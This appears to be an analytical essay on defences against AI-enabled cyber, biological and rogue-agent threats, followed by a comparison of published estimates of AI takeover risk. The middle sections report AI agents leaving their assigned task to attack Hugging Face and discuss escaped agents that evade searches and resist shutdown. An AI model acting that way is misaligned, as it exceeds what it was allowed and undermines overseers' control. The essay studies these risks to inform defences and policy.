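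Companies that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* summarises an Anthropic research report on flaws that an unreleased Claude model found in Google's Chrome. Anthropic says Google gave these flaws 62 official identifiers and has patched them. These companies have paid engineers who know the code and can release an update without asking anyone else. By contrast, some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and many volunteers have other jobs.

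OpenAI's Daybreak programme puts more emphasis on repairs. Its tool for finding and repairing flaws has scanned more than 30,000 codebases, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). People marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software judged that another 500,000 were. The second number is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked it. A related project pays security researchers to verify reports, remove duplicates and test patches before they reach volunteers. Its first five-day effort uncovered hundreds of possible flaws and led to dozens of accepted patches.

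It is harder to show that this work has prevented attacks. VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws first, or that attackers had easier ways in. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing similar organisations with and without the repairs.

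### How much time defenders have

How long defenders have to prepare depends on how soon attackers get comparable models. AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, and in June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within six to twelve months.

A single repair can fit into that period. If a specialist takes two weeks to check a flaw, the maintainer takes two weeks to write a patch, and users take three months to install it, the repair takes about four months. Three months may be realistic for installation, since Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that Moody's had found a typical delay of that length even for flaws attackers were already using. But this estimate assumes that the specialist and the maintainer each start at once. If the report waited two months for each of them, the repair would take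 about eight months, and by then criminals may have a model that can find the same flaw.

Hospitals and other users can limit what an attacker can do with a flaw that nobody has repaired yet. Without any AI company taking part, they can require a second proof of identity when staff log in, divide up their networks and keep records of activity.

### Who would replace a cooperative developer

Glasswing and Daybreak exist because two leading developers chose to run them. Anthropic now offers three levels of access and vets members of the least restricted level together with the US government. OpenAI has two levels, and it checks users' identities and monitors how they use the models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, in the company's own test, a model from the less restricted level carried out 95% of advanced hacking requests, compared with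 2% for a general model that approved defenders use at the other level. Most defensive work doesn't need such requests, but testing whether a flaw is dangerous sometimes does.

A leading developer with no serious safety staff might release its model to everyone on the same day, giving defenders no head start over attackers. Defenders could at least buy access. If the developer kept the model for internal use, they couldn't, and they might not know what it could do.

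Trailing developers are the most obvious replacement. If another company overtook Anthropic and OpenAI, those two could keep searching for flaws with their weaker models. Anthropic says that many publicly available models already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Defenders could also run open-weight models on their own computers, as Hugging Face did to read its attacker's log. Both approaches would help most against criminals using similar models, and less against the leader's own system, which might find flaws that the weaker models had missed.

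Governments and foundations can pay specialists to check software flaws and maintainers to repair them, since the capacity for this work is scarcer than the capacity to find flaws. Anthropic has reported far fewer flaws than it has found because checking them takes so many people, and maintainers repair far fewer than it reports. Funding would relieve both shortages whoever had the best model. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access for hospitals and other essential services, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers, but only for six months. A public fund could commit for longer.

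Access can also end for reasons outside a developer's control. In 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive suspending all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October Anthropic was offering a later version of Mythos to defenders, but a hospital or software maintainer would be wise not to depend on a single model.

### Screening DNA orders

Biological defences have to work against people and, in the worst case, an AI system trying to start an epidemic. Making a virus from its genetic sequence normally requires DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders first compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. If there is a match, a biologist examines the order and staff check who the customer is, where they work and whether their purpose makes sense. The company then fills the order,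 refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

A DNA company can start screening orders quickly because the software and lists of dangerous sequences already exist, and a group of large suppliers has screened orders voluntarily since 2009. Getting every supplier to screen takes much longer and probably requires laws in many countries. Screening works best when a customer orders something already on a list and less well against a new design that resembles nothing known, so the lists and software need continual updating.

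### A trial of AI help for novices

Screening matters more if AI enables untrained people to do dangerous laboratory work. In February 2026, Hong and others reported a randomised trial of AI help for 153 laboratory novices. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with AI help succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial gives no sign that AI helped. But with so few successes, it could easily have missed a fairly large effect, such as AI doubling the true success rate.

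The trial's models also date from mid-2025. xAI's Grok 4, released that July, scored far above the human baseline on VCT, the written test of practical virus work. The trial therefore suggests that a model can do very well on such a test and still give novices little help in the lab. Whether this is true of late-2026 models is unknown. They may be better at explaining mistakes or giving guidance from photographs, but novices may still lack the manual skill.

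### Detecting an outbreak early

Public health agencies can look for a new disease before doctors recognise it. They collect sewage from cities or airports, or swabs from volunteers, and read the genetic material in the samples. Computers then search the results for known threats and for unfamiliar sequences that become more common each week. Specialists check anything suspicious and warn hospitals.

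An agency with laboratories can set up sewage sampling in months and get results within days. During the Covid pandemic, sewage sometimes showed a rise in infections before local test results did. Searching for an unknown disease is harder, because samples contain huge numbers of harmless and unfamiliar organisms.

Detecting an outbreak even slightly earlier can be valuable. If infections double every four days, an agency that raises the alarm 12 days earlier will find an eighth as many people infected. The benefit disappears if officials spend those 12 days arguing about whether to act, or if the disease has already spread everywhere after months of infecting people without symptoms.

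### Masks and cleaner air

Even the first Covid vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Until a vaccine is ready, people who run power stations, water supplies and hospitals need a way to keep working safely.

An N95 mask's filter catches at least 95% of test particles. Air can leak around the edges, so American workplace rules assume that a well-fitted mask cuts the particles the wearer inhales by only 90%. Reusable rubber respirators last longer and are easier to stockpile. A hospital can buy them within weeks in normal times, but probably not once a pandemic starts and other hospitals want them too. Staff also need to fit them and practise using them beforehand.

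Owners of buildings can bring in more outdoor air, pass indoor air through filters or install ultraviolet lamps that inactivate germs. In a simple model of a well-mixed room, a person's chance of infection is

P = 1 − e^(−d),

where d is the dose the person breathes in. The dose is inversely proportional to the amount of clean air the room gets. If visitors would otherwise have a 30% chance of infection, tripling the clean air cuts the dose to a third and the chance to about 11%.

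A school can put portable filters in its classrooms in a few weeks, while rebuilding the ventilation of a city's schools and offices would take years. Experiments in tuberculosis wards have shown that ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling greatly reduce infections in test animals that breathe the wards' air. The effect on people is harder to measure because they also catch diseases at home and on buses, so the case for clean air in ordinary buildings relies more on physics than on trials.

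People can use this equipment without knowing which disease is coming or who made it, but it does little against diseases that spread through food, water or insects.

### Denying computing power to unauthorised agents

An AI agent is unauthorised if nobody entitled to run it has agreed to what it is doing. It might be a copy that escaped from a developer, or an agent that has left its assigned task to use other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. To keep running, it needs computing power and usually accounts and money. Companies other than its developer control many of the sources of these.

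Cloud providers, which rent out computers, can ask new customers for proof of identity and the name of a responsible person, and confirm that the business exists. They can ask for more from anyone who wants enough processors to run a large model, and check again when the use of an account changes suddenly. Banks make similar checks, and a provider could introduce them within months. A rule for all providers would take longer because countries would have to agree on it. These checks catch some human fraud, but that is only indirect evidence of how they would work against an AI agent.

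Computer owners can also look for theft of computing power. Criminals have long hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency, so many administrators already watch for unexplained bills, busy processors, new accounts and unusual traffic. Running a large model takes a lot of computing power and would often leave similar signs. A company can set up such alarms in days, but someone has to understand them. OpenAI's staff received an alert about its agents two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and saw no need to stop the agents.

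### Sharing reports and shutting agents down

Each victim may see only a small part of what an unauthorised AI agent is doing. A cloud provider might notice a strange account, a hospital a stolen password, and a bank a suspicious payment. If all three send reports in the same format to a national response centre, its staff can compare times, addresses and files, and warn other organisations. Many countries already have such centres for ordinary cyberattacks, so they could collect reports about AI agents without building a new system.

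The Hugging Face attack shows why this would help. OpenAI and Hugging Face each held evidence the other needed, and they took a week after the attack to put it together. But companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and a careless developer has more to hide than most. Governments could require companies to report serious incidents and protect those that report promptly from some of the consequences.

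A shutdown procedure lists what staff should do once a report of an unauthorised agent is confirmed. They disconnect the affected machines, cancel the passwords and keys the agent could have used, and save the logs. Then they look for copies on other machines and restore the systems from clean backups. The organisation has to decide in advance who can order a shutdown outside working hours and which machines it can safely disconnect. A hospital can write a first version in a few weeks, but it will find the mistakes only by practising the procedure.

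Organisations that run agents can make such an emergency less likely. OpenAI advises security teams to keep agents in isolated environments, specify which systems they may touch and review risky actions beforehand. A separate program can do some of this reviewing, so small organisations can afford it, though OpenAI recommends human oversight for higher-risk work.

Each of these measures is fairly easy to test on its own, but it is much harder to rehearse an incident in which an agent moves between companies and countries, notices that people are looking for it and changes its behaviour.

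These measures largely fail to cover an agent running on the leading developer's own computers. It doesn't need to rent or steal processors, and no outside provider can cut it off. A careless developer may see nothing wrong with what the agent is doing, or may depend on it too much to switch it off. Outsiders would then need a government with the authority and technical knowledge to order a shutdown.

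### Ranking the defences

The table ranks the three fields by how little their defences need from the leading developer and how well those defences would hold against an AI system stronger than the defenders' own. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested the defences against such a system.

| Rank | Field | Need for the leading developer | Strength against a more capable system |
|---|---|---|---|
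| 1 | Biology | Almost none for masks, clean air, outbreak detection and DNA screening | Good for physical protection, weaker for screening and detection |
| 2 | Computing | Useful for finding flaws early, unnecessary for most repairs | Moderate, because some flaws will remain |
| 3 | Unauthorised agents | Little for agents elsewhere, great for agents on its own computers | Poor, because the agent can adapt to the search |

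Biology comes first because physical protection, such as masks and air filters, doesn't depend on outthinking the attacker. A more capable AI might design a more dangerous virus, but the virus would still have to get through the filter. This protection has limits, because the AI could look for a disease that doesn't spread through the air or persuade people to stop wearing masks. DNA screening and outbreak detection are more like computer security, since they rely on recognising a threat.

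In computing, a repair that closes a flaw completely remains useful against a stronger attacker. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and the defenders' AI can find 900 of them while the attacker's can find 990. If the defenders repair all 900, the attacker may still find 90, and one serious flaw could be enough to break in. Dividing networks and keeping offline backups would then matter more than searching for flaws again.

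Efforts against unauthorised agents rank last on both measures. They are still worthwhile because early agents may be clumsy and may depend on ordinary cloud accounts. This field deals most directly with loss of control, but it gives outsiders the least power inside a bottom-tier developer's own data centres, where the developer would cause the most worry. Biology ranks highest partly because its task is narrower. Good masks could save millions of people from an engineered disease, but they would not stop an AI system that gained power without using a disease.

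## The survival odds that plan authors give

Several people who write plans for advanced AI have estimated how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Their figures range from below 1% to above 95%, partly because they disagree about the risk, but also because they mean different events by "catastrophe" and assume different circumstances.

Conditional survival odds are the chance of avoiding catastrophe if a particular situation comes about, such as the bottom tier. They leave open how likely that situation is. Someone could think that the bottom tier would probably end in disaster and still be fairly hopeful, because they don't expect the world to end up there. To get an overall risk, a forecaster multiplies the risk in each tier by the chance of ending up in that tier, then adds the results:

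P(catastrophe) = sum over all tiers of P(tier) × P(catastrophe given that tier).

As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance of the bottom tier, where the risk is 75%, and a 90% chance of something better, where the risk averages 20%. The overall risk is 7.5% + 18%, or about 26%. The bottom tier is by far the most dangerous, but it contributes less than a third of the total.

### Takeover, extinction and dictatorship

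Authors disagree about how many people an AI takeover would kill. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill a large fraction of humanity but thinks extinction is unlikely. He warns that the notes are low-effort and that the topic is very speculative.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin replied that he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He thinks people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively as a side effect of explosive industrial growth. He estimates a 29% chance of extinction (or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions), an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He calculates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average, so most of that 63% must be futures without a takeover.

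Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what people do. That is reasonable for someone choosing between ways to prevent a takeover, since losing control of the future would be terrible even if many people lived. It is less helpful to a reader who wants to know what "survival" covers.

Some catastrophes don't involve misaligned AI. Terrorists could use obedient AI to make a biological weapon, or a company's chief executive could use it to seize power. Members of AI Futures Project have guessed that, if the world avoids an AI takeover, there is a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive will become dictator this way.

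### Why a 75% takeover risk does not mean a 25% chance of survival

Among these authors, only Greenblatt gives a figure for the bottom tier. He puts the risk of AI takeover at 75% under Plan E, compared with 7% under Plan A. Both numbers come from the same machine-written abstract as his lead times and are worth checking against his post before relying on them. The abstract omits the figures for the tiers in between.

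Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover in the bottom tier at 75%. The chance that somebody survives also depends on how often a takeover kills everyone, so it isn't simply the remaining 25%. Greenblatt's notes on fatalities give 10% and 90% as examples of how likely a person might think it is that a takeover kills everyone. The table combines his 75% with each of these values and with 50%.

| Chance that a takeover kills everyone | Extinction through takeover | Takeover with survivors | No takeover |
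|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 67.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 25% |

The takeover risk is the same in every row, but the chance of extinction through takeover varies ninefold. Greenblatt thinks extinction is unlikely even after a takeover, so his 75% is compatible with humanity probably surviving in some form.

The 25% of futures without a takeover include some bad ones. If 2% to 20% of that group ended in a chief executive's dictatorship, the chance of a good outcome would fall by 0.5 to 5 percentage points. The risk of dictatorship might be higher than average at a bottom-tier company, because nobody restrains its leaders either. So on Greenblatt's figure, the chance of avoiding every kind of catastrophe is somewhat below 25%, while the chance that at least some people live is probably far above it.

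### What the other authors assumed

Kokotajlo's best-known estimate, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report it, is a roughly 15% chance of "total catastrophe" even if the world adopts *AI 2040*'s Plan A, which includes a verified slowdown. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, where one bullet in six chambers gives a chance of about 17%. The plan's authors give only a 5% to 20% chance that Plan A, or something like it, will happen.

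Kokotajlo's 15% is about twice Greenblatt's 7% for a plan with the same letter. The plans are similar but not identical, and "total catastrophe" may include outcomes other than takeover, such as the dictatorships that also worry Kokotajlo, so the gap is weak evidence that they disagree.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that, in the world as it is now, AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people. He was describing a race between companies that still employ serious safety staff. He would presumably be more pessimistic if the leading developer had none, but he gives no figure for that case.

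The alignment roadmap accompanying *AI 2040* is meant for a responsible leader that will make great sacrifices to prevent a takeover. Even so, it describes takeover as arguably the most likely outcome. This could mean a risk above 50%, or only that takeover is more likely than any other single outcome. The roadmap gives no figure for a bottom-tier leader, but Greenblatt puts the risk there at 75%. If the roadmap means a risk above 50%, a responsible leader would be less than 25 percentage points safer than a bottom-tier one. That would be a disappointing gain from having safety staff, though still an enormous benefit given what is at stake.

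Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on AI risk, is much more pessimistic. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) quotes him as putting the chance of extinction at "at least 95%" if current trends continue. The article adds that leading scientists and the heads of three AI companies share his view, but its evidence is that they signed a joint statement about reducing the risk of extinction, which doesn't commit them to the 95% figure.

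Soares's number comes with two conditions. He told Persuasion that his claim is about what happens if anyone builds artificial superintelligence. The host of a Carnegie Endowment podcast summarised his position as extinction unless countries quickly agree to a binding freeze on most advanced AI research. Soares gives no separate figure for the bottom tier. On his view, the tiers below an international halt may hardly differ, because if any company that builds superintelligence kills everyone, employing ten safety researchers makes little difference.

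Karnofsky has described a future closer to the bottom tier. He assumed that the communities and research fields working on misaligned AI would barely grow in size or influence and would make no highly surprising discoveries. He still saw "a nontrivial chance" of avoiding takeover, but he gave no number and added that this was obviously not good enough. His scenario is milder than the bottom tier because a field that barely grows can still have people inside the leading company.

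Other researchers think AI takeover is unlikely by default. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel puts the existential risk from power-seeking AI at 0.4% by 2070, though he believes even this justifies major efforts to understand and reduce it. The same page reports that Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on human feedback, guesses there is a 22% chance of AI takeover.

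Neither Garfinkel nor Christiano gives a figure for the bottom tier, and their general estimates are not a substitute. Garfinkel's 0.4% covers all scenarios up to 2070, including those in which nobody builds a sufficiently powerful system. If he thought such a system had a one-in-five chance of arriving by then, his estimate of the risk given its arrival would be 2%. If he also expected its developer to be careful, his estimate for a reckless developer would be higher still.

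| Author | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | Plan E, the bottom tier | 75% |
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | Plan A | 7% |
| Kokotajlo | Total catastrophe | Plan A of *AI 2040* | About 15% |
| Kokotajlo | AI systems turning on people | Current race | More likely than not |
| Alignment roadmap | AI takeover | Responsible leader, 1 to 12 months ahead | Arguably the most likely outcome |
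| Soares | Extinction | Current trends continue | At least 95% |
| Karnofsky | Avoiding takeover | Almost no growth in safety work | "Nontrivial" |
| Christiano | AI takeover | No plan specified | 22% |
| Garfinkel | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070, no plan specified | 0.4% |

### Why the authors disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Karnofsky thinks that aligning the first AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy, or even no problem at all, but might also be extremely hard. He is more hopeful if training rewards are highly accurate, so that a system seldom does well by deceiving or manipulating its supervisors. Such a system might simply learn to do what they intend.

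This reason for hope applies poorly to the bottom tier, where nobody has the job of finding cases in which a system earned its reward by cheating. A reckless developer could still get lucky, but only if alignment is easy even with careless training.

Soares expects alignment to fail for reasons that better staffing would not remove. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), he argues that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, which makes the systems unpredictable, and that nobody gets a second attempt with superintelligence. He also argues, by comparison with computer security, that alignment is nearly impossible at present.

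Kokotajlo is more hopeful than Soares about what time can achieve. He thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in a few months, because developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat some of their training. He doubts that human researchers could solve the problem by themselves in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people could do it in a few years. This offers little hope for a bottom-tier developer, which would neither wait that long nor know whether its AI researchers were trustworthy.

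Authors also differ about what happens after somebody succeeds. Karnofsky hopes that careful developers would use their safe systems to slow or stop the careless ones, and that aligned systems would come to outnumber misaligned ones. He accepts that numbers might not help if attack is much easier than defence. In the bottom tier, the careful companies would have to compensate for their weaker capability with numbers or cooperation.

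People also disagree because they trust different kinds of evidence. Soares and Kokotajlo reason mainly from how AI systems work and how companies behave. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) looked for historical events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations, and used them to estimate how often such events go badly.

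His estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on which events he included and how he combined them. The averages lay between about 0.03% and 4%. His estimates of how much control AI would gain were much higher, with averages of about 16% to 26% of the resources people control now. He concluded that history gives good reason for concern, but that most of the comparisons do not support a probability of doom above 50%.

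Freitas Groff's method guards against being persuaded by a story with a weak step in it. But no company has ever built something more capable than everyone who might stop it, and the result depends heavily on which imperfect comparison a person prefers. His figures are also a starting point for the general case. Someone who learned that the leading developer had no safety staff should raise them, but the comparisons don't show by how much.

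### What moves the total

A simple model helps to separate the disagreements. Suppose that the leading developer avoids a takeover if alignment proves easy, meaning that ordinary training by a careless company produces a system that never tries to take over. Call the chance of this e. If alignment is not easy, people avoid a takeover only if outsiders do enough, and the chance of that is a. Then

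P(no takeover) = e + (1 − e) × a.

If e is 20% and a is 6%, both invented figures, the result is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.06, or about 25%. Luck accounts for 20 points of that, and outside action for just under 5. If outsiders doubled their chance of success to 12%, the total would rise to about 30%.

The table shows the chance of no takeover for other values.

| Chance that alignment is easy | Outside action never suffices | Suffices 6% of the time | Suffices 12% | Suffices 24% |
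|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11% | 16% | 28% |
| 20% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 53% | 56% | 62% |
| 80% | 80% | 81% | 82% | 85% |

Disagreement about how easy alignment is affects the survival odds most. If outside action has a 6% chance of working, someone who thinks alignment has an 80% chance of being easy gets 81%, while someone who puts that chance at 5% gets 11%. Raising the chance that outside action works from 0% to 24% adds 19 points in the second row and only 5 in the last. Soares and Garfinkel could therefore agree completely about what outsiders can achieve and still give very different survival odds.

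Kokotajlo's war games show the same dependence. His team has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. In most of them, the players raced and put AI systems in charge of more and more, until the systems could easily have taken over if misaligned. The outcome then often depended on whether the person playing the AI systems had decided they were aligned. The games are useful for studying how governments and companies might behave under pressure, but they can't be used to estimate e, because a player chooses its value.

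Outsiders can't make alignment intrinsically easier, so the chance that outside action suffices when alignment is hard matters more to their decisions than the chance that alignment is easy. The overall survival estimate doesn't show how large the first chance is. A 25% chance of no takeover could come from a 10% chance that alignment is easy and a 17% chance that outside action suffices when it isn't, or from 24% and about 1%. Outsiders who doubled their chance of success would add 15 percentage points to the total in the first case and 1 point in the second. Two people who both accept Greenblatt's 75% chance of takeover could therefore disagree about whether outside work is worth doing.

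The difficulty of alignment probably comes in degrees. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is easy, a 30% chance that it is moderately hard and a 50% chance that it is extremely hard. If outside action suffices in 15% of the moderate cases and 0.6% of the extreme ones, the total chance of survival is again about 25%. Nearly all of the outsiders' contribution now comes from the moderate cases, where a cheap technique or a few months' delay might be enough. Doubling their success rate in those cases adds 4.5 percentage points, while doubling it in the extreme cases adds only 0.3.

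The 6% could combine several routes. If easily adopted techniques, pressure and defences each had an independent 2% chance of being enough, at least one would succeed about 6% of the time. The chances probably aren't independent. A developer that ignores such techniques may also be good at resisting pressure, and an AI system strong enough to get round one kind of defence may get round the rest. If the three tended to fail together, the combined chance would be below 6%.

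Outsiders can also try to leave the bottom tier. By Greenblatt's figures, moving from Plan E to Plan A cuts takeover risk by 68 percentage points. If campaigners raised the chance of that move by 7 points, they would cut the overall risk by almost 5 points, as much as outsiders gain in the main example by doubling their 6%. This is a strong case for political work, provided that the plans themselves cause the difference in risk.

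### How far to trust the figures

Nobody has a track record of predicting AI takeovers, because there have been none. Some of these authors have done well on nearer-term questions. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in AI forecasting for 2025. That is good evidence that he follows AI closely and can assign sensible probabilities to uncertain events, but weaker evidence for the 75% figure, which depends on systems that don't exist and on how hard an unsolved problem turns out to be.

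Even the outcome would be weak evidence of who was right. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75% and another puts it at 95%. A takeover would favour the second forecaster by only about 1.3 to 1, and there may be nobody left to compare the forecasts. The absence of a takeover would favour the first by 5 to 1, but it could still be luck. Forecasters normally improve by making many predictions and checking how often they are right, which they can't do with a single event of this kind.

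Superforecasters, people who have predicted world events unusually well, also disagree with experts about the danger. In one comparison reported in *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, the median expert gave a 12% chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and the median superforecaster gave 2%. For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.4%. The experts know more about the technology, but people who choose to study a danger may already have found it worrying. Neither group was estimating the risk from a developer with no safety staff.

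What people say in public may also differ from what they think. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* argued that AI safety researchers had tended to word their public estimates of the risk on the low side. One example was a 2019 draft by Christiano, whose wording led journalists to conclude that the risk of a sudden or violent takeover was relatively low. Published estimates of the risk may also be skewed upward, because an author with a book or a campaign to promote may get more attention with a frightening number, and a person who thinks the danger is tiny has little reason to write a plan.

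The conditions on these estimates are often unclear as well. "Plan E" could mean that the leading developer has no safety staff when it builds its first dangerous system, or that it never hires any. The difference matters because a developer or a government may change its mind. In several of Kokotajlo's games, leaders abruptly tried to shut everything down after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre, though usually too late. If Greenblatt's 75% risk estimate includes the chance of such late reversals, the risk without them would be higher.

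Greenblatt may also have assumed that academics, campaigners and rival companies would do roughly what they do now. If so, his 25% already includes their expected success, and only additional work could improve on it. Adding the benefits of all outside work to the 25% would then count some of them twice.

Another difficulty is that a lack of safety staff is evidence about the rest of the situation. A company without them may also be moving faster or keeping more secrets than its rivals, and either would leave outsiders with less time and information. The invented figures below compare two kinds of world.

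| | Slow and open development | Fast or secret development |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is easy enough for the developer | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that outside action suffices otherwise | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of no takeover | 37% | 12% |

If 30% of all futures were fast or secret, the average chance of avoiding a takeover would be about 29%. If 60% of bottom-tier futures were fast or secret, the average for that tier would be about 22%. A forecaster who applied the overall 30% share to the bottom tier would overestimate its odds by more than 7 points, which is more than outsiders gained by doubling their success in the main example.

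A company might also have let its safety staff go because its models had behaved well for years and the staff seemed to have nothing to do. If the models really were aligned, alignment would be easier than most people feared, and the bottom tier would be less dangerous than it looked. But good behaviour is weak evidence against scheming, so the company's confidence should raise the estimated odds of survival only slightly.

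This kind of correlation also weakens the calculation about moving from Plan E to Plan A. Countries that could agree on a ten-year slowdown would probably have competent governments, clear evidence of danger and some trust in one another, all of which would reduce the risk under any plan. Some of the 68-point gap therefore reflects these conditions rather than the plan itself. A campaign that got a less prepared world to sign the same agreement would still help, but probably by less than 68 points.
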